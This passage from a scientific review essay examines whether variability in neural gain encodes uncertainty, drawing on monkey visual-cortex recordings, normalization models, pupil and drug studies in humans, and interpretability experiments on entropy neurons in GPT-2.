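Most neurons showed a much weaker relationship. The median correlation was 0.49, so uncertainty accounted for about a quarter of the variation in a typical neuron's gain variability. Averaging over all the neurons first gave a correlation of 0.80. The relationship is therefore fairly clear in the population, but a single neuron would be a poor guide to uncertainty even if another brain area could measure its gain variability perfectly.

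The Fano factor, a more familiar measure of variability, is the variance of the spike count divided by the mean. Its average correlation with uncertainty was −0.06, compared with 0.40 for gain variability. In the modulated Poisson model, the Fano factor equals 1 + v²λ, where v is gain variability and λ is the mean spike count, so it depends on both. A neuron with a mean of 50 spikes and a gain variability of 0.10 has a Fano factor of 1.5. If a more uncertain stimulus reduces the mean to 8 and raises gain variability to 0.25, the Fano factor is still 1.5.

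Hénaff and colleagues also found that neurons with larger increases in gain variability at low contrast tended to have larger increases at high spread, with a correlation of 0.69. They took this as a sign that one mechanism responds to uncertainty regardless of its source. However, they measured both increases from the same baseline, the narrowest mixture at high contrast. If they underestimated a neuron's gain variability in that condition, both increases would look too large, so chance errors alone would produce some positive correlation.

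It is also debatable whether a wide mixture of gratings makes the visual system uncertain. A neural population could accurately represent that many orientations are present. Its Fisher information about the central orientation would still be low, because that quantity is calculated as if the population encoded only one orientation.

### Uncertainty about texture

V2 neurons respond differently to different visual textures, such as water and flowers, but the V1 neurons that provide their input do not. If gain variability reflects uncertainty about whatever a neuron encodes, an image without a clear texture should increase gain variability in V2 but not in V1.

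Hénaff and colleagues tested this with recordings of responses to artificial images based on 15 photographs. Some preserved a photograph's texture, while others kept only its mix of coarse and fine detail and looked like unstructured noise. In V2, gain variability was typically about 16% higher for the noise images, but in V1 the median difference was zero.

Gain variability is harder to estimate when a neuron responds weakly, which could create a false difference between the two kinds of image. The researchers therefore simulated neurons with the same mean responses as the real ones but constant gain variability, and compared the real differences with the simulated ones.

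The 16% effect is modest, but the contrast between the areas makes it better evidence than the orientation result. If noise images destabilized visual neurons for some general reason, V1 neurons should have become less stable too.

### Noise in the denominator

Hénaff and colleagues traced the link between gain variability and uncertainty to divisive normalization. In their version, a neuron's mean firing rate is

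f = (g / N)ᵖ

where g is the neuron's own drive, N is the normalization signal (a constant plus the summed drive of nearby neurons) and p is an exponent. Real neurons are noisy, so their summed activity must be noisy too. Adding a random error ε to the denominator gives

rate = (g / (N + ε))ᵖ = f × (1 + ε/N)⁻ᵖ

If the error is small compared with N, this is approximately

rate ≈ f × (1 − pε/N)

The rate is now the usual response multiplied by a number that fluctuates around 1, which is a fluctuating gain. If ε has a standard deviation of η, the standard deviation of the gain is

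v = pη / N

Gain variability (v) therefore equals the noise (η) times the exponent (p), divided by the normalization signal (N). Hénaff and colleagues' fit to the population gave p = 2 and η = 0.35, so v = 0.7 / N. Gain variability is then 0.25 when the normalization signal is 2.8, and 0.10 when it is 7.

The noise is the same size for every stimulus, so it changes a large denominator by a smaller percentage than a small one. The denominator tends to be large for stimuli that are easy to judge. High contrast raises N by driving the surrounding neurons harder. Hénaff and colleagues assumed that the neurons in the pool are narrowly tuned, so a wide spread lowers N. A larger denominator therefore goes with less uncertainty, whereas in a transformer a larger normalization scale makes the output distribution flatter.

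The denominator measures how strongly the stimulus drives the pool, which usually matches how clear the stimulus is, but nothing in the mechanism calculates a probability. Drive and clarity could diverge if a second strong grating appeared at right angles to the first. The pool would become more active, so the formula predicts lower gain variability, but the orientation of the first grating might be harder to judge. This experiment could show whether gain variability follows uncertainty or only stimulus strength.

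The formula fitted the existing data well. Hénaff and colleagues took p and the constant in N from the neurons' mean responses, then set η using the average gain variability at high contrast. With no further adjustment, the model predicted how much gain variability would rise at low contrast. Statistical tests did not reject the model in either case, though they used only averages over all the neurons.

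*Neuronal response variability as a product of divisive normalization* (Ruddy, Cole and colleagues, 2020) discusses a similar model by Coen-Cagli and Solomon in which both the drive and the denominator are noisy. In V1 recordings from anaesthetized macaques viewing gratings of different contrasts, stronger normalization went with less variable spiking and weaker correlations between neurons.

*Size tuning of neural response variability in laminar circuits of macaque* describes a similar pattern when stimulus size changed instead of contrast. As the stimulus grew from 0.1 degrees across to the size of the neuron's receptive field (the patch of the visual scene it responds to), firing rates rose and the Fano factor fell in every layer of V1. If gain variability were constant, the Fano factor would have risen with the firing rate. A noisy denominator can explain the fall. If the mean count doubles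 from 10 to 20 while gain variability halves from 0.4 to 0.2, the Fano factor drops from 2.6 to 1.8.

These results are good evidence that gain variability depends on the stimulus, but weaker evidence that it represents uncertainty. Larger or higher-contrast stimuli would reduce gain variability through normalization even if no other part of the brain used the information.

### Reading gain variability in time to use it

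An animal has to judge uncertainty quickly, because its eyes usually rest on one point for only a few hundred milliseconds. Another brain area could estimate how much a neuron's gain varies from that neuron alone if the gain changed many times in that period, but not if it stayed nearly constant, because the neuron would then supply only one value.

Hénaff and colleagues compared these possibilities by counting the same spikes in windows ranging from 62.5 milliseconds to 1 second. Fast changes in gain would mostly average out in the longer windows, while slow changes would not. For example, a gain that changed every 62.5 milliseconds would take 16 values in a second, so the variance due to gain would shrink to a sixteenth of v²λ².

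The slow version fitted better in 85.5% of cases. The method was somewhat biased towards it, wrongly choosing it for 19% of simulated neurons with fast gain. That bias is too small to explain the result, but the comparison covered only two extremes.

Rupasinghe and colleagues removed that restriction by letting the gain drift continuously. In recordings from 654 V1 neurons, their model predicted held-out spikes better than models in which the gain stayed constant throughout a trial or changed independently from moment to moment. For one example neuron, their fitted values imply that the logarithm of the gain had a correlation of 0.84 with its value 300 milliseconds earlier and 0.59 with its value a second earlier. Gain therefore changes within a trial, but slowly enough that a brief glance still provides little more than one independent value per neuron.

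Two other results from Rupasinghe and colleagues fit the normalization account. The variance of the gain fell after a stimulus appeared, as it should if the stimulus enlarges the denominator. Letting each of 72 grating orientations have its own gain statistics barely improved the predictions, which makes sense if gain variability depends on uncertainty, because rotating a grating doesn't make it harder to see.

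In their comparison of brain areas tested with similar kinds of gratings, the variance of the gain increased from the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye, to V1 and again to V2. Hénaff and colleagues expect uncertainty about a feature to grow as noisy neurons pass on information about it, so this may be a real increase in uncertainty. But a brain area using this signal would need to adjust for the normal level in the area sending it.

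Since one neuron is too slow, Hénaff and colleagues suggested comparing many neurons at the same moment. Neurons in the same small column of cortex prefer similar stimuli, so they should respond about equally if their gains are equal. Differences beyond those expected from random spiking would then reveal the gain variability:

v² ≈ (variance across neurons − mean) / mean²

If the neurons in a column average 10 spikes and the variance across them is 16.25, v² is 0.0625 and v is 0.25. In a simulation with 250 neurons in five groups, this estimate closely followed the true value. But real neurons in a column don't have identical tuning, and the formula would count differences in tuning as differences in gain.

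In a second simulation, Hénaff and colleagues used a more powerful decoder to estimate orientation and gain variability together. Trials with higher estimated gain variability had larger orientation errors, with a correlation of 0.99 after grouping the trials. However, the decoder first estimated the contrast and spread of the stimulus, then used the fitted model to convert them into a gain variability. Average responses also carry information about contrast and spread, so the simulation doesn't show how much the variability itself contributed.

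Comparing neurons also works only if their gains differ. Suppose every neuron in the column has a gain of 1.25 on some trial. The mean rises from 10 to 12.5, and random spiking gives a variance of 12.5 across neurons, so the formula returns zero. This method would therefore not detect a global gain, however much it fluctuated between trials.

This creates a tension within the theory, because nearby neurons that divide by the same noisy denominator should have gains that rise and fall together, and the method can't detect shared variation. Hénaff and colleagues simulated partly shared gain and found that decoded gain variability still tracked uncertainty when neurons shared two-thirds of the gain variance and the decoder had less than 100 milliseconds. But some of the variation has to be private to each neuron, so whether the method works in the brain depends on how much of the gain variance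 real neurons share.

### Gain shared across a population

In *The Nature of Shared Cortical Variability*, Lin, Okun and colleagues (2015) recorded from many neurons in visual cortex at once. They could explain most of the shared variability with two factors: a gain that multiplied every neuron's response to the stimulus by the same amount, and an additive factor that affected some neurons more than others. The balance between the two could shift over time, so even a population with a clear global gain may have other shared fluctuations.

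Rabinowitz, Goris and colleagues (2015), in *Attention stabilizes the shared gain of V4 populations*, examined how shared gain changes with attention. They used electrode recordings from area V4, a later stage of visual processing, in both hemispheres of two macaques. The monkeys watched two striped patches flash repeatedly and had to report when one changed orientation. A cue indicated which side would change and was correct 80% of the time.

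The analysis used only responses to the patches before any change, so the stimulus was the same each time. Rabinowitz and colleagues modelled each neuron's firing rate as

rate = drive × exp(a × cue + b × drift + w × modulator)

The drift changed slowly over minutes, and the modulator was a faster signal shared by many neurons. Each neuron had its own weights a, b and w. The researchers knew the cue but had to infer the other two signals from the spikes.

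Two modulators explained most of the shared structure that remained after accounting for the cue and the drift. Although the model had no information about where the neurons were, each modulator mainly affected neurons on one side of the brain. The two modulators were almost uncorrelated, so each side had its own broad shared gain.

When a monkey attended to a patch, the modulator on the side of the brain that processed that patch varied 23% less on average. Most neurons also responded more strongly. This drop in variability accounted for 62% of the fall in the Fano factor and 71% of the fall in noise correlations, which measure how much pairs of neurons fluctuate together when the stimulus is constant.

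Attention usually makes visual judgments more accurate, so the uncertainty theory would predict that it reduces gain variability. The observed reduction is useful evidence because the image did not change, so stimulus strength can't explain it. But Rabinowitz and colleagues also found that the modulators depended on whether the monkey had been rewarded on the previous trial, and that they helped predict what it would do next. Shared gain may therefore reflect motivation or wandering attention as well as uncertainty about the image.

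The modulators tended to affect neurons more strongly, through larger weights, if those neurons were better at distinguishing the original orientation from the changed one (correlation 0.42). If two neurons have weights of 1 and 0.5, a modulator value of 0.2 raises their responses by 22% and 11%. That changes the ratio between their responses, which a uniform global gain would preserve. *Targeted V1 comodulation supports task-adaptive sensory decisions* applies a similar model to V1, in which a few shared signals multiply neurons' responses, with a separate strength for each neuron.

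### Rival explanations of the same variability

According to the sampling account, the brain represents a probability distribution through variable responses, and the spread of those responses represents uncertainty. Each pattern of activity corresponds to one possible interpretation of the scene, drawn at random according to its probability. Activity stays fairly stable when the image is clear, because the possible interpretations are similar, and varies more when the image is faint or ambiguous.

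The sampling account and the theory of Hénaff and colleagues both predict more variable responses to more uncertain stimuli, so this correlation can't distinguish them. Timing can rule out some versions of the sampling account. If one group of neurons produces samples one after another, its activity has to change quickly to produce a useful range of samples within a single glance. The slow changes in gain count against that version, but they are compatible with a version in which many neurons carry different samples at the same time.

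Sampling models and noisy-denominator models also differ in how the variability arises. Most sampling models need neurons to exchange signals repeatedly before their activity reflects the right distribution. A noisy denominator links variability to uncertainty in one pass, without explicit inference.

Probabilistic population codes explain part of the data without using variability as a signal. In the theory of Ma and colleagues, fewer spikes mean a less certain estimate. The contrast results of Hénaff and colleagues fit this, since low contrast reduced responses, though it also raised gain variability. Hénaff and colleagues argue that a code based only on average responses can't fully explain the data, because variability also changes systematically with uncertainty. That change could still be a side effect of normalization that the brain ignores.

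Private and shared gain would affect such a code differently. The total spike count already reflects a shared gain. But if each neuron's gain fluctuates separately, some neurons get too much weight and others too little, so the estimate becomes less accurate while the average spike count stays about the same. A brain area that relied on the spike count would be overconfident, and it could correct this by also taking gain variability into account. Recordings from many neurons could show whether animals make this correction.

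Spike counts also can't show what causes the gain to change. Hénaff and colleagues acknowledge that gain is a statistical description, and that the same fluctuations could come from neuromodulators or from changes in a neuron's membrane voltage. Settling this would require recordings from inside cells.

### From variability to confidence

The monkeys in the main experiment were anaesthetised, so they could not make judgments or express confidence. Peters and Azimi Asrari (2025), in *How brains build higher order representations of uncertainty*, adopt a definition on which brain activity represents something only if it statistically matches that thing and the animal uses that activity to perceive, reason or act. By that standard, Hénaff and colleagues have found a candidate for a representation of uncertainty, but no evidence that the brain uses it.

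Hénaff and colleagues cite an experiment with awake animals in which uncertainty decoded from populations of V1 neurons helped explain the animals' choices. The decoder could use any pattern in the activity, so the result suggests that V1 carries usable information about uncertainty but doesn't show that gain variability is the source. Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris (2022) later combined stimuli of varying uncertainty with population recordings and a decoder to extract both a visual feature and its uncertainty from neural activity.

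Peters and Azimi Asrari discuss a 2023 model from Boundy-Singer and others that treats confidence as a noisy estimate of how reliable a decision is, and argue that the brain may also combine its current estimate of uncertainty with what it has learned about how noisy such signals usually are. For example, people may have mistaken expectations about how reliable their peripheral vision is, which could explain why their confidence there doesn't always match their accuracy. An animal could therefore be overconfident even if the gain variability of its neurons tracked uncertainty perfectly.

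Hénaff and colleagues suggest a stronger test, in which an animal sees the same stimulus many times. If gain variability matters for perception, the animal should make larger errors on trials when gain differs more between neurons. If it also matters for confidence, the animal should be less willing to bet on its answer on those trials. Even then, some other change in brain state could affect both gain and behaviour. To rule this out, researchers would have to change gain variability directly while keeping the neurons' average responses the same.

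## Pupil, brain-imaging and drug studies of gain in humans

Researchers can rarely record from single neurons in healthy people, so human studies of gain rely on indirect evidence. Pupil size roughly indicates arousal, and brain scans can show how strongly a region represents one option over others. Experimenters can also intervene with drugs that strengthen or weaken a neuromodulator, although these drugs act on many circuits at once.

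### What pupil size measures

Even in constant light, pupils widen when people are alert, surprised or working hard at something. In *The Pupil‐Brain System at Rest*, Liu, Kotz and colleagues (2026) review the evidence that noradrenaline contributes to this. In monkeys, the pupil reaches its widest point about 310 milliseconds after neurons fire in the locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of noradrenaline. Clonidine, which reduces noradrenaline activity, tends to shrink people's pupils, and atomoxetine, which increases it, tends to widen them.

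Other neuromodulators affect the pupil too. Reimer, McGinley and colleagues (2016), in *Pupil fluctuations track rapid changes in adrenergic and cholinergic activity in cortex*, found that quick dilations in mice accompany bursts of activity in noradrenaline fibres, while longer ones accompany sustained activity in acetylcholine fibres. In another mouse experiment, *A functional topography within the cholinergic basal forebrain for encoding sensory cues*, acetylcholine neuron activity could account for up to 80% of the variation in slow pupil changes.

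The human evidence is similarly unspecific. Lloyd, de Voogd and colleagues (2023), in *Pupil size reflects activation of subcortical ascending arousal system nuclei during rest*, scanned 74 people and found that pupil size correlated with activity in six arousal centres that together supply noradrenaline, acetylcholine, dopamine and serotonin. The correlations appeared only when they assumed a much shorter delay than usual between changes in pupil size and the scanner signal. With the standard timing used in an earlier study, they could not reproduce that study's link between pupil size and the locus coeruleus.

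Pupil size would be a poor guide to locus coeruleus activity at any single moment even if noradrenaline were the only thing that affected the pupil. Megemont, McBurney-Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Pupil diameter is not an accurate real-time readout of locus coeruleus activity*, recorded pupil diameter and locus coeruleus spiking in mice. More spikes generally went with larger dilations, but only the largest dilations, fewer than 10% of the total, predicted the spiking accurately. The same artificial stimulation of the locus coeruleus also produced different dilations in different sessions, although the tracked neurons responded consistently. Averaging over many trials helps with the inaccuracy of single dilations, but less with the differences between sessions.

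Adaptive gain theory distinguishes bursts of noradrenaline from high baseline activity. Researchers often infer which mode a person is in by comparing baseline pupil size with the size of pupil responses. Thompson, Joshi and Gold (2026), in *Limitations of pupil diameter as a proxy for modes of locus coeruleus*, tested this inference in monkeys. The relationship between baseline and response in the pupil did not predict the corresponding relationship in the locus coeruleus.

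A wide pupil also doesn't show that gain has risen equally throughout the brain. *Coupling of pupil- and neuronal population dynamics reveals diverse influences of arousal* compared pupil size with activity across the human cortex and found that the effects of arousal varied between regions. The paper argues against treating the arousal system as a uniform controller of the whole cortex.

### Pupil size and the entropy of beliefs

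Muller, Mars and colleagues (2019), in *Control of entropy in neural models of environmental state*, used pupil size to study how people become less sure of something they have learned. Participants repeatedly chose among four options. One paid out 70% or 90% of the time and the others 20%, and the best option changed after about 20 trials. The participants knew the payout rates but not how often the best option changed. Of 22 volunteers, 19 provided usable brain scans and 16 also provided usable pupil data.

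The researchers calculated what an ideal observer would believe after each outcome. Because the best option might have changed since the last trial, this observer always moves its beliefs slightly towards treating all four options as equally likely:

new belief = 0.95 × old belief + 0.05 × 0.25

If the observer gives one option a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, this "leak" changes them to about 0.93 and 0.02. The 5% leak raises entropy from 0.17 to 0.32 nats, and a 25% leak would raise it to 0.74 nats. Muller and colleagues asked whether noradrenaline might produce something like a larger leak in the brain.

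Their main analysis used only trials in the middle of a long run of identical choices, about 201 of each person's 800, to separate changes in belief from changes in behaviour. They trained a classifier on half of the scans to recognize which option a person had chosen, then applied it to the other half. They measured representation strength as the classifier's odds for the chosen option relative to the others. In the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, the representation was stronger when the ideal observer was more certain. This held in 18 of 19 people, and the effect was large (Cohen's d = 1.58). The classifier could also identify choices from visual and motor cortex, but representation strength there did not vary with certainty.

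After a missed reward, larger increases in pupil size from one trial to the next went with larger drops in representation strength (t(15) = −2.94, p = 0.01, standardized effect about 0.7). After a reward there was no relationship (t(15) = 0.37, p = 0.71), and the two results differed significantly. Since the ideal observer's uncertainty rose almost exclusively after missed rewards, pupil size predicted increases in uncertainty but not decreases. The pattern also appeared on trials when people were exploring, though the evidence was weaker (t(15) = −2.38, p = 0.03).

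The analysis controlled for the ideal observer's own change in entropy, so the pupil data contained information beyond the fact that an outcome was surprising. However, only 16 people had pupil data, and a drop in representation strength could mean that the person's beliefs spread across more options or that the region's signal became noisier. Certainty was also almost inseparable from expected reward in this task, although Muller and colleagues found the same relationship after removing the effect of value on overall activity.

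They also looked for the source of the pupil signal. The anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region that monitors outcomes, was more active when uncertainty rose, and its activity predicted pupil dilation. But this activity did not directly predict the change in orbitofrontal cortex, so the evidence that the first region affects the second is incomplete.

Even if noradrenaline caused the change in belief, it might not have done so through gain. Suppose an observer's beliefs are 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001. A 5% leak reduces the ratio between the first two only from 10 to 8.9, but cuts the ratio between the last two from 9 to 1.6. Lowering a gain that multiplies log probabilities would shrink both log ratios by the same proportion. Representation strength compares the chosen option with all the others together, so it can't be used to distinguish a leak from a lower gain.

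### A network whose gain rises with uncertainty

Wainstein, Whyte and colleagues (2025) combined pupil measurements, a simulation and brain scans in *Evidence from pupillometry, fMRI, and RNN modelling*. They analysed data from 35 people who watched drawings change in 15 steps from one object into another, such as a shark into a plane. The viewers pressed a button at each step to indicate which object they saw.

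Pupils began to widen about three images before the reported switch and were widest at the switch. Larger dilations were associated with earlier switches (t(27) = −2.65, one-tailed p = 0.007). But pupils dilate in response to task-relevant events in general, as Zhang, Marshev and Brascamp (2025) point out in *The pupil response to perceptual switches*. A dilation at a switch could therefore be a response to an event the viewer has to report rather than a sign of what caused the switch.

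The simulation tested whether a rise in gain could cause earlier switches. Wainstein and colleagues trained 50 recurrent neural networks, whose units feed back on one another, to report which of two inputs was stronger. In each trial, one input fell steadily from 1 to 0 while the other rose from 0 to 1. The trained networks were about 97% accurate. The researchers then made the gain g of every unit depend on the network's uncertainty:

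τ × dg/dt = 1 − g + γH

Here H is the entropy of the network's classification, γ sets how strongly uncertainty affects gain, and τ sets how quickly gain changes. When the network is certain, gain settles at 1. With two categories, entropy can't exceed 0.69 nats, so if γ is 0.6, gain can rise to at most about 1.4.

Raising γ made the networks switch sooner. They had developed two competing groups of excitatory units, one for each category, and inhibitory units that suppressed one group or the other. Higher gain strengthened the suppression of the currently dominant group. Disabling the inhibitory units responsible made switches come much later. Raising the gain of the inhibitory units alone also made the networks switch sooner, while raising the gain of the excitatory units alone did not, so the effect didn't require a gain change throughout the network.

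The networks settled into a stable pattern of activity when the input was clear. When the input was ambiguous and gain was high, that pattern became unstable and activity began to oscillate, which silenced the winning group of units and let the other take over. Higher gain therefore made the network more likely to switch away from its current answer, whereas higher gain on the logits of a softmax would concentrate probability on the leading answer. The effects differ because gain in these networks acts on units that keep influencing one another.

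This shows that uncertainty-driven gain is sufficient to speed up switching in such a network. The result wasn't guaranteed, since the researchers had not trained the networks to switch faster at high gain. But they chose the rule connecting uncertainty to gain, so the simulation can't show that brains follow it. They also measured only when the answer changed, not whether confidence became better calibrated.

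Wainstein and colleagues drew two predictions from the simulation and tested them on brain scans from 17 other people doing a similar task. The first was that overall brain activity should change fastest at the moment of a perceptual switch. The second was that the brain's "energy landscape" should flatten at that moment, making large changes in activity less improbable. They defined the energy of a change as

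E = ln(1 / P)

where P is the probability of a change of that size. A change with a probability of 1% has an energy of 4.6, and one with a probability of 10% has an energy of 2.3. In the networks, stronger uncertainty-driven gain lowered the energy of large changes.

Both predictions held. The researchers summarized brain-wide activity as a few patterns and focused on the one most closely associated with switching. Its rate of change peaked at the switch, and the energy per unit of change was lowest around then.

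These tests are weak evidence for gain in particular. A pattern selected because it responds to switches is likely to change quickly when one occurs. Many other mechanisms could produce an abrupt change in brain activity when perception changes. The pupil data and the scans came from different people, so the study couldn't test whether brain activity changed faster on trials with larger dilations.

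### Blocking noradrenaline and acetylcholine

Drug experiments can show that changing a neuromodulator affects learning, because researchers assign the drug at random. Lawson, Bisby and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational, Pharmacological, and Physiological Determinants of Sensory Learning under Uncertainty*, gave 40 people either a placebo or 40 milligrams of propranolol, which blocks one family of noradrenaline receptors. Participants heard a tone that helped predict whether they would see a face or a house. The relationship between tones and pictures changed over time, and visual noise made some pictures harder to recognize.

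People on propranolol updated their beliefs about the tones more slowly (p = 0.04). Their expectations also had more influence on their reaction times when the pictures were noisy. Both effects fit Yu and Dayan's proposal that noradrenaline shifts the balance from prior expectations towards new evidence. The drug did not significantly change people's estimates of how quickly the relationship was changing (p = 0.14), although the theory links noradrenaline most closely with unexpected change.

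In the placebo group, pupils widened when people had larger prediction errors about the relationship between tones and pictures, or when they estimated that this relationship was changing faster. Propranolol weakened both effects without changing the average pupil response. This is better evidence that noradrenaline is involved than a pupil correlation alone. Propranolol also lowered heart rate and blood pressure, so some of its effects might have started outside the brain. Average reaction times did not change, which makes drowsiness an unlikely explanation.

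In *Pharmacological Fingerprints of Contextual Uncertainty*, Marshall, Mathys and colleagues (2016) compared three neuromodulators in one experiment with 128 people. They gave each person a placebo or a drug that blocked receptors for noradrenaline (prazosin), acetylcholine (biperiden) or dopamine (haloperidol). Participants pressed a button for each of 1,200 images, whose order followed a hidden rule that changed every 50 trials.

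Marshall and colleagues fitted a model of learning to the reaction times. They proposed that noradrenaline affects learning after unexpected changes, acetylcholine affects whether people attribute a surprise to chance or to a change in the rule, and dopamine helps people use their uncertainty to respond quickly.

Biperiden had the clearest effects on reaction times, slowing responses relative to placebo (d = 0.79), including on trials that followed a rare event (d = 0.90). Biperiden blocks the M1 receptor, and blocking that receptor lowered the gain of neurons in mouse cortex, so reduced gain is a plausible cause of the slowing. But no one measured gain in these participants. Also, 86% of those on biperiden thought they had received an active drug, compared with 50% on placebo, so their expectations may have affected their responses.

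### Raising noradrenaline

Experiments that increase noradrenaline have produced less consistent results. In *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning*, 102 people learned about rewards during stable periods and periods of frequent change. Methylphenidate, which raises both noradrenaline and dopamine, made them adjust their learning rate more between the two, as a good learner should. The effect was significant when people learned from direct experience, but not when they had to infer the value of an option.

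By contrast, *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* (Jepma and colleagues, 2016) found no average effect of atomoxetine on learning rate (p = 0.89) in thirty people who did the task on both the drug and a placebo. Their estimated expectation of change was also similar in both sessions (0.33 and 0.31 per trial). The drug's effect instead depended on how fast each person learned without it. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* describes a similar dependence for the stimulant methamphetamine.

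One explanation is that performance is best at an intermediate level of noradrenaline. A drug that raises noradrenaline would then help people who start below that level and harm those who start above it, and the two effects could cancel in the average. The idea is plausible, but it can explain almost any result unless researchers predict in advance who will improve. Regression to the mean could also produce a similar pattern, because someone who learns unusually fast in one session partly by chance will tend to learn more slowly in the next, even without a drug.

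Atomoxetine had a clearer effect on choice in *Pharmacological and pupillary evidence for the noradrenergic contribution to reinforcement learning*, which tested people with Parkinson's disease. A single 40 mg dose raised β, the inverse temperature of their choices, so they more consistently chose the option they valued most. They also chose correctly more often, and their pupils responded more strongly. This fits Doya's hypothesis that noradrenaline reduces randomness in choice. However, Parkinson's disease damages the locus coeruleus, so the drug may have corrected a deficit. Consistent choice was also the right strategy in this task, because the best option stayed the same.

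This could still be consistent with Muller and colleagues' finding that signs of higher noradrenaline went with less certain beliefs, if noradrenaline flattens beliefs while making choices follow them more closely. Suppose a person values two options at 0.9 and 0.2 and has a β of 3. They choose the better one 89% of the time. If a surprise moves the values to 0.7 and 0.3 and doubles β to 6, they choose it 92% of the time. An observer who saw only the choices would hardly notice either change. Muller and colleagues suggest a similar division, in which noradrenaline affects the temperature of choices in one brain region and the values in another.

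### Surprise and confidence during learning

In *Brain dynamics for confidence-weighted learning*, people's pupils were larger when their confidence was lower. The author suggests that noradrenaline might raise the gain on incoming evidence when confidence is low, as precision-weighting theory predicts. But the study did not manipulate noradrenaline or measure gain.

Recent research has compared brain activity during learning with maps of where neuromodulators can act. Across four brain-imaging experiments, activity related to confidence was distributed similarly over the cortex whether people were learning about sights, sounds or rewards. The density of 20 types of receptor and transporter accounted for 13% to 30% of the explainable variation in these confidence maps, compared with 19% to 26% in maps of surprise and 11% in a comparison map of language processing.

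The noradrenaline transporter, which removes noradrenaline after its release, contributed most to the surprise maps. In three experiments, regions with more of the transporter responded more strongly to surprise, but in the reward experiment the relationship reversed. An opioid receptor contributed most to the confidence maps, a result that none of the main gain theories had predicted. These results suggest where to look next, but receptor density shows only where a chemical can act, not when the brain releases it or whether it changes gain.

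The drug experiments could provide more direct evidence about confidence, but they mostly measured learning rates, reaction times and choices. Faster learning can result from low confidence in old beliefs or from high confidence in new evidence. To distinguish these, researchers would need to ask people on and off the drug how sure they are, and compare their stated confidence with their accuracy.

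## Ablation experiments on entropy neurons in language models

Researchers can easily fix one neuron's activation in a language model, run the same text again and compare the two sets of probabilities. They can't do this in a person's brain, because drugs act on many circuits at once and no one can replay a moment with a single neuron held still. The idea that some neurons control a transformer's confidence through its final normalization step comes from experiments of this kind in 2024. Researchers used small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, and studied GPT-2 Small, from 2019, most closely.

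### How researchers noticed the neurons

Each layer of a transformer contains thousands of neurons. A neuron's input weights determine how active it is at a given token. Its output weights form a fixed vector, which is multiplied by the neuron's activation and added to the residual stream. The neuron can therefore change the stream by different amounts, but only along one line. To estimate a neuron's effect on the prediction, researchers often multiply its output weights by the unembedding matrix. The result shows how much the neuron would raise or lower each token's logit if there were no normalization step.

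*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) introduced a tool that draws GPT-2's information flow as a graph. While browsing these graphs, Katz and Belinkov noticed neurons that seemed to be always active. Across 100 factual prompts in GPT-2 Medium, each of the last six layers had at least one neuron that ranked among the layer's 100 most active, out of 4,096, more than 85% of the time. These neurons had unusually large output weights, but the weights hardly favoured any token over another. They suggested that the neurons might add a sort of constant bias to the residual stream. They ran no ablations and did not link the neurons to the model's confidence.

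Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, came across similar neurons while comparing copies of GPT-2 trained from different random initial weights. Training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so they expected a neuron with large weights to do something useful enough to justify the penalty. Most of the largest neurons in GPT-2 Medium were uninteresting, and many simply responded to the start of a text. The 15th largest, however, was in the final layer, where it could affect only the next-token prediction, yet its estimated effect varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron in the model.

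Gurnee and colleagues suspected that the neuron worked through the normalization scale, much like a temperature setting. To test this, they fixed its activation at a series of values and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Raising the neuron's activation made the normalization scale much larger and increased the entropy, while the rank of the correct token mostly stayed the same. Activating a neuron one layer earlier, whose output weights pointed in nearly the opposite direction (a cosine similarity of −0.886, where −1 means exactly opposite), reduced the scale and lowered the entropy.

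Forcing a neuron to take extreme values shows what effects it can have, but not whether it has them on ordinary text. Gurnee and colleagues noted this limitation, and reported cases in which raising the first neuron's activation lowered entropy instead of raising it.

### Why the neurons need directions that the unembedding barely amplifies

RMSNorm cancels any uniform rescaling of the final state, and *Layer Normalization* (2016) shows the same for LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses. A neuron can therefore lower the gain on the logits only by lengthening the state in a direction that has almost no direct effect on them.

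Suppose a model's final state has three coordinates and its RMSNorm has no learned weights. The unembedding uses only the first two coordinates and gives three tokens the scores x₁, x₂ and −x₁. The table shows the effects of three different changes to a final state that starts at (3, 1, 0).

| Change | Final state | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1, 0) | 1.64, 0.55, −1.64 | 0.73, 0.24, 0.03 |
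| Double every entry | (6, 2, 0) | 1.64, 0.55, −1.64 | 0.73, 0.24, 0.03 |
| Add 4 to the second coordinate | (3, 5, 0) | 0.89, 1.49, −0.89 | 0.34, 0.61, 0.06 |
| Add 4 to the third coordinate | (3, 1, 4) | 1.02, 0.34, −1.02 | 0.61, 0.31, 0.08 |

Doubling the state has no effect. Adding to the second coordinate changes the top token. Adding to the third coordinate multiplies all three logits by 0.62, which raises entropy from 0.67 to 0.87 nats without changing the top token.

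The factor comes from the lengths of the two states, √10 and √26. In general, if the part of the state that the unembedding uses has length r and the part that it ignores has length n, then

gain = r / √(r² + n²)

compared with a state that has no ignored part. Small additions do very little. Adding 1 to the third coordinate instead of 4 would multiply the logits by 0.95, which helps explain why these neurons have such large output weights.

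A neuron would have difficulty lowering the gain by instead shrinking the part of the state that the unembedding uses, because that part points in a different direction for every prediction, while the neuron's output vector is fixed.

The effect also depends on the starting value in the ignored direction. If the third coordinate starts at −4, adding 4 brings it to zero and makes the prediction more confident. This could explain why Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw entropy fall when they expected it to rise, and why two neurons with opposite output weights could have opposite effects. They did not test this explanation.

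### Separating the direct effect from the effect of normalization

Stolfo and colleagues set out to test whether entropy neurons use this mechanism on ordinary text. They started by searching the final layer of GPT-2 Small for neurons with large output weights and little variation in their effect on the logits. For each neuron, they compared the direction of its output weights with the unembedding vector of every token, then took the variance of these similarities across the vocabulary:

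LogitVar = variance over tokens of cos(output weights, token's unembedding vector)

In the three-coordinate example, a neuron that writes only to the first coordinate has similarities of 1, 0 and −1, with a variance of 0.67. A neuron that writes only to the third has similarities of 0, 0 and 0, with a variance of zero. A neuron that raised every logit by the same amount would also have a low variance, and softmax would cancel its direct effect. Stolfo and colleagues selected six neurons with low variance and large output weights.

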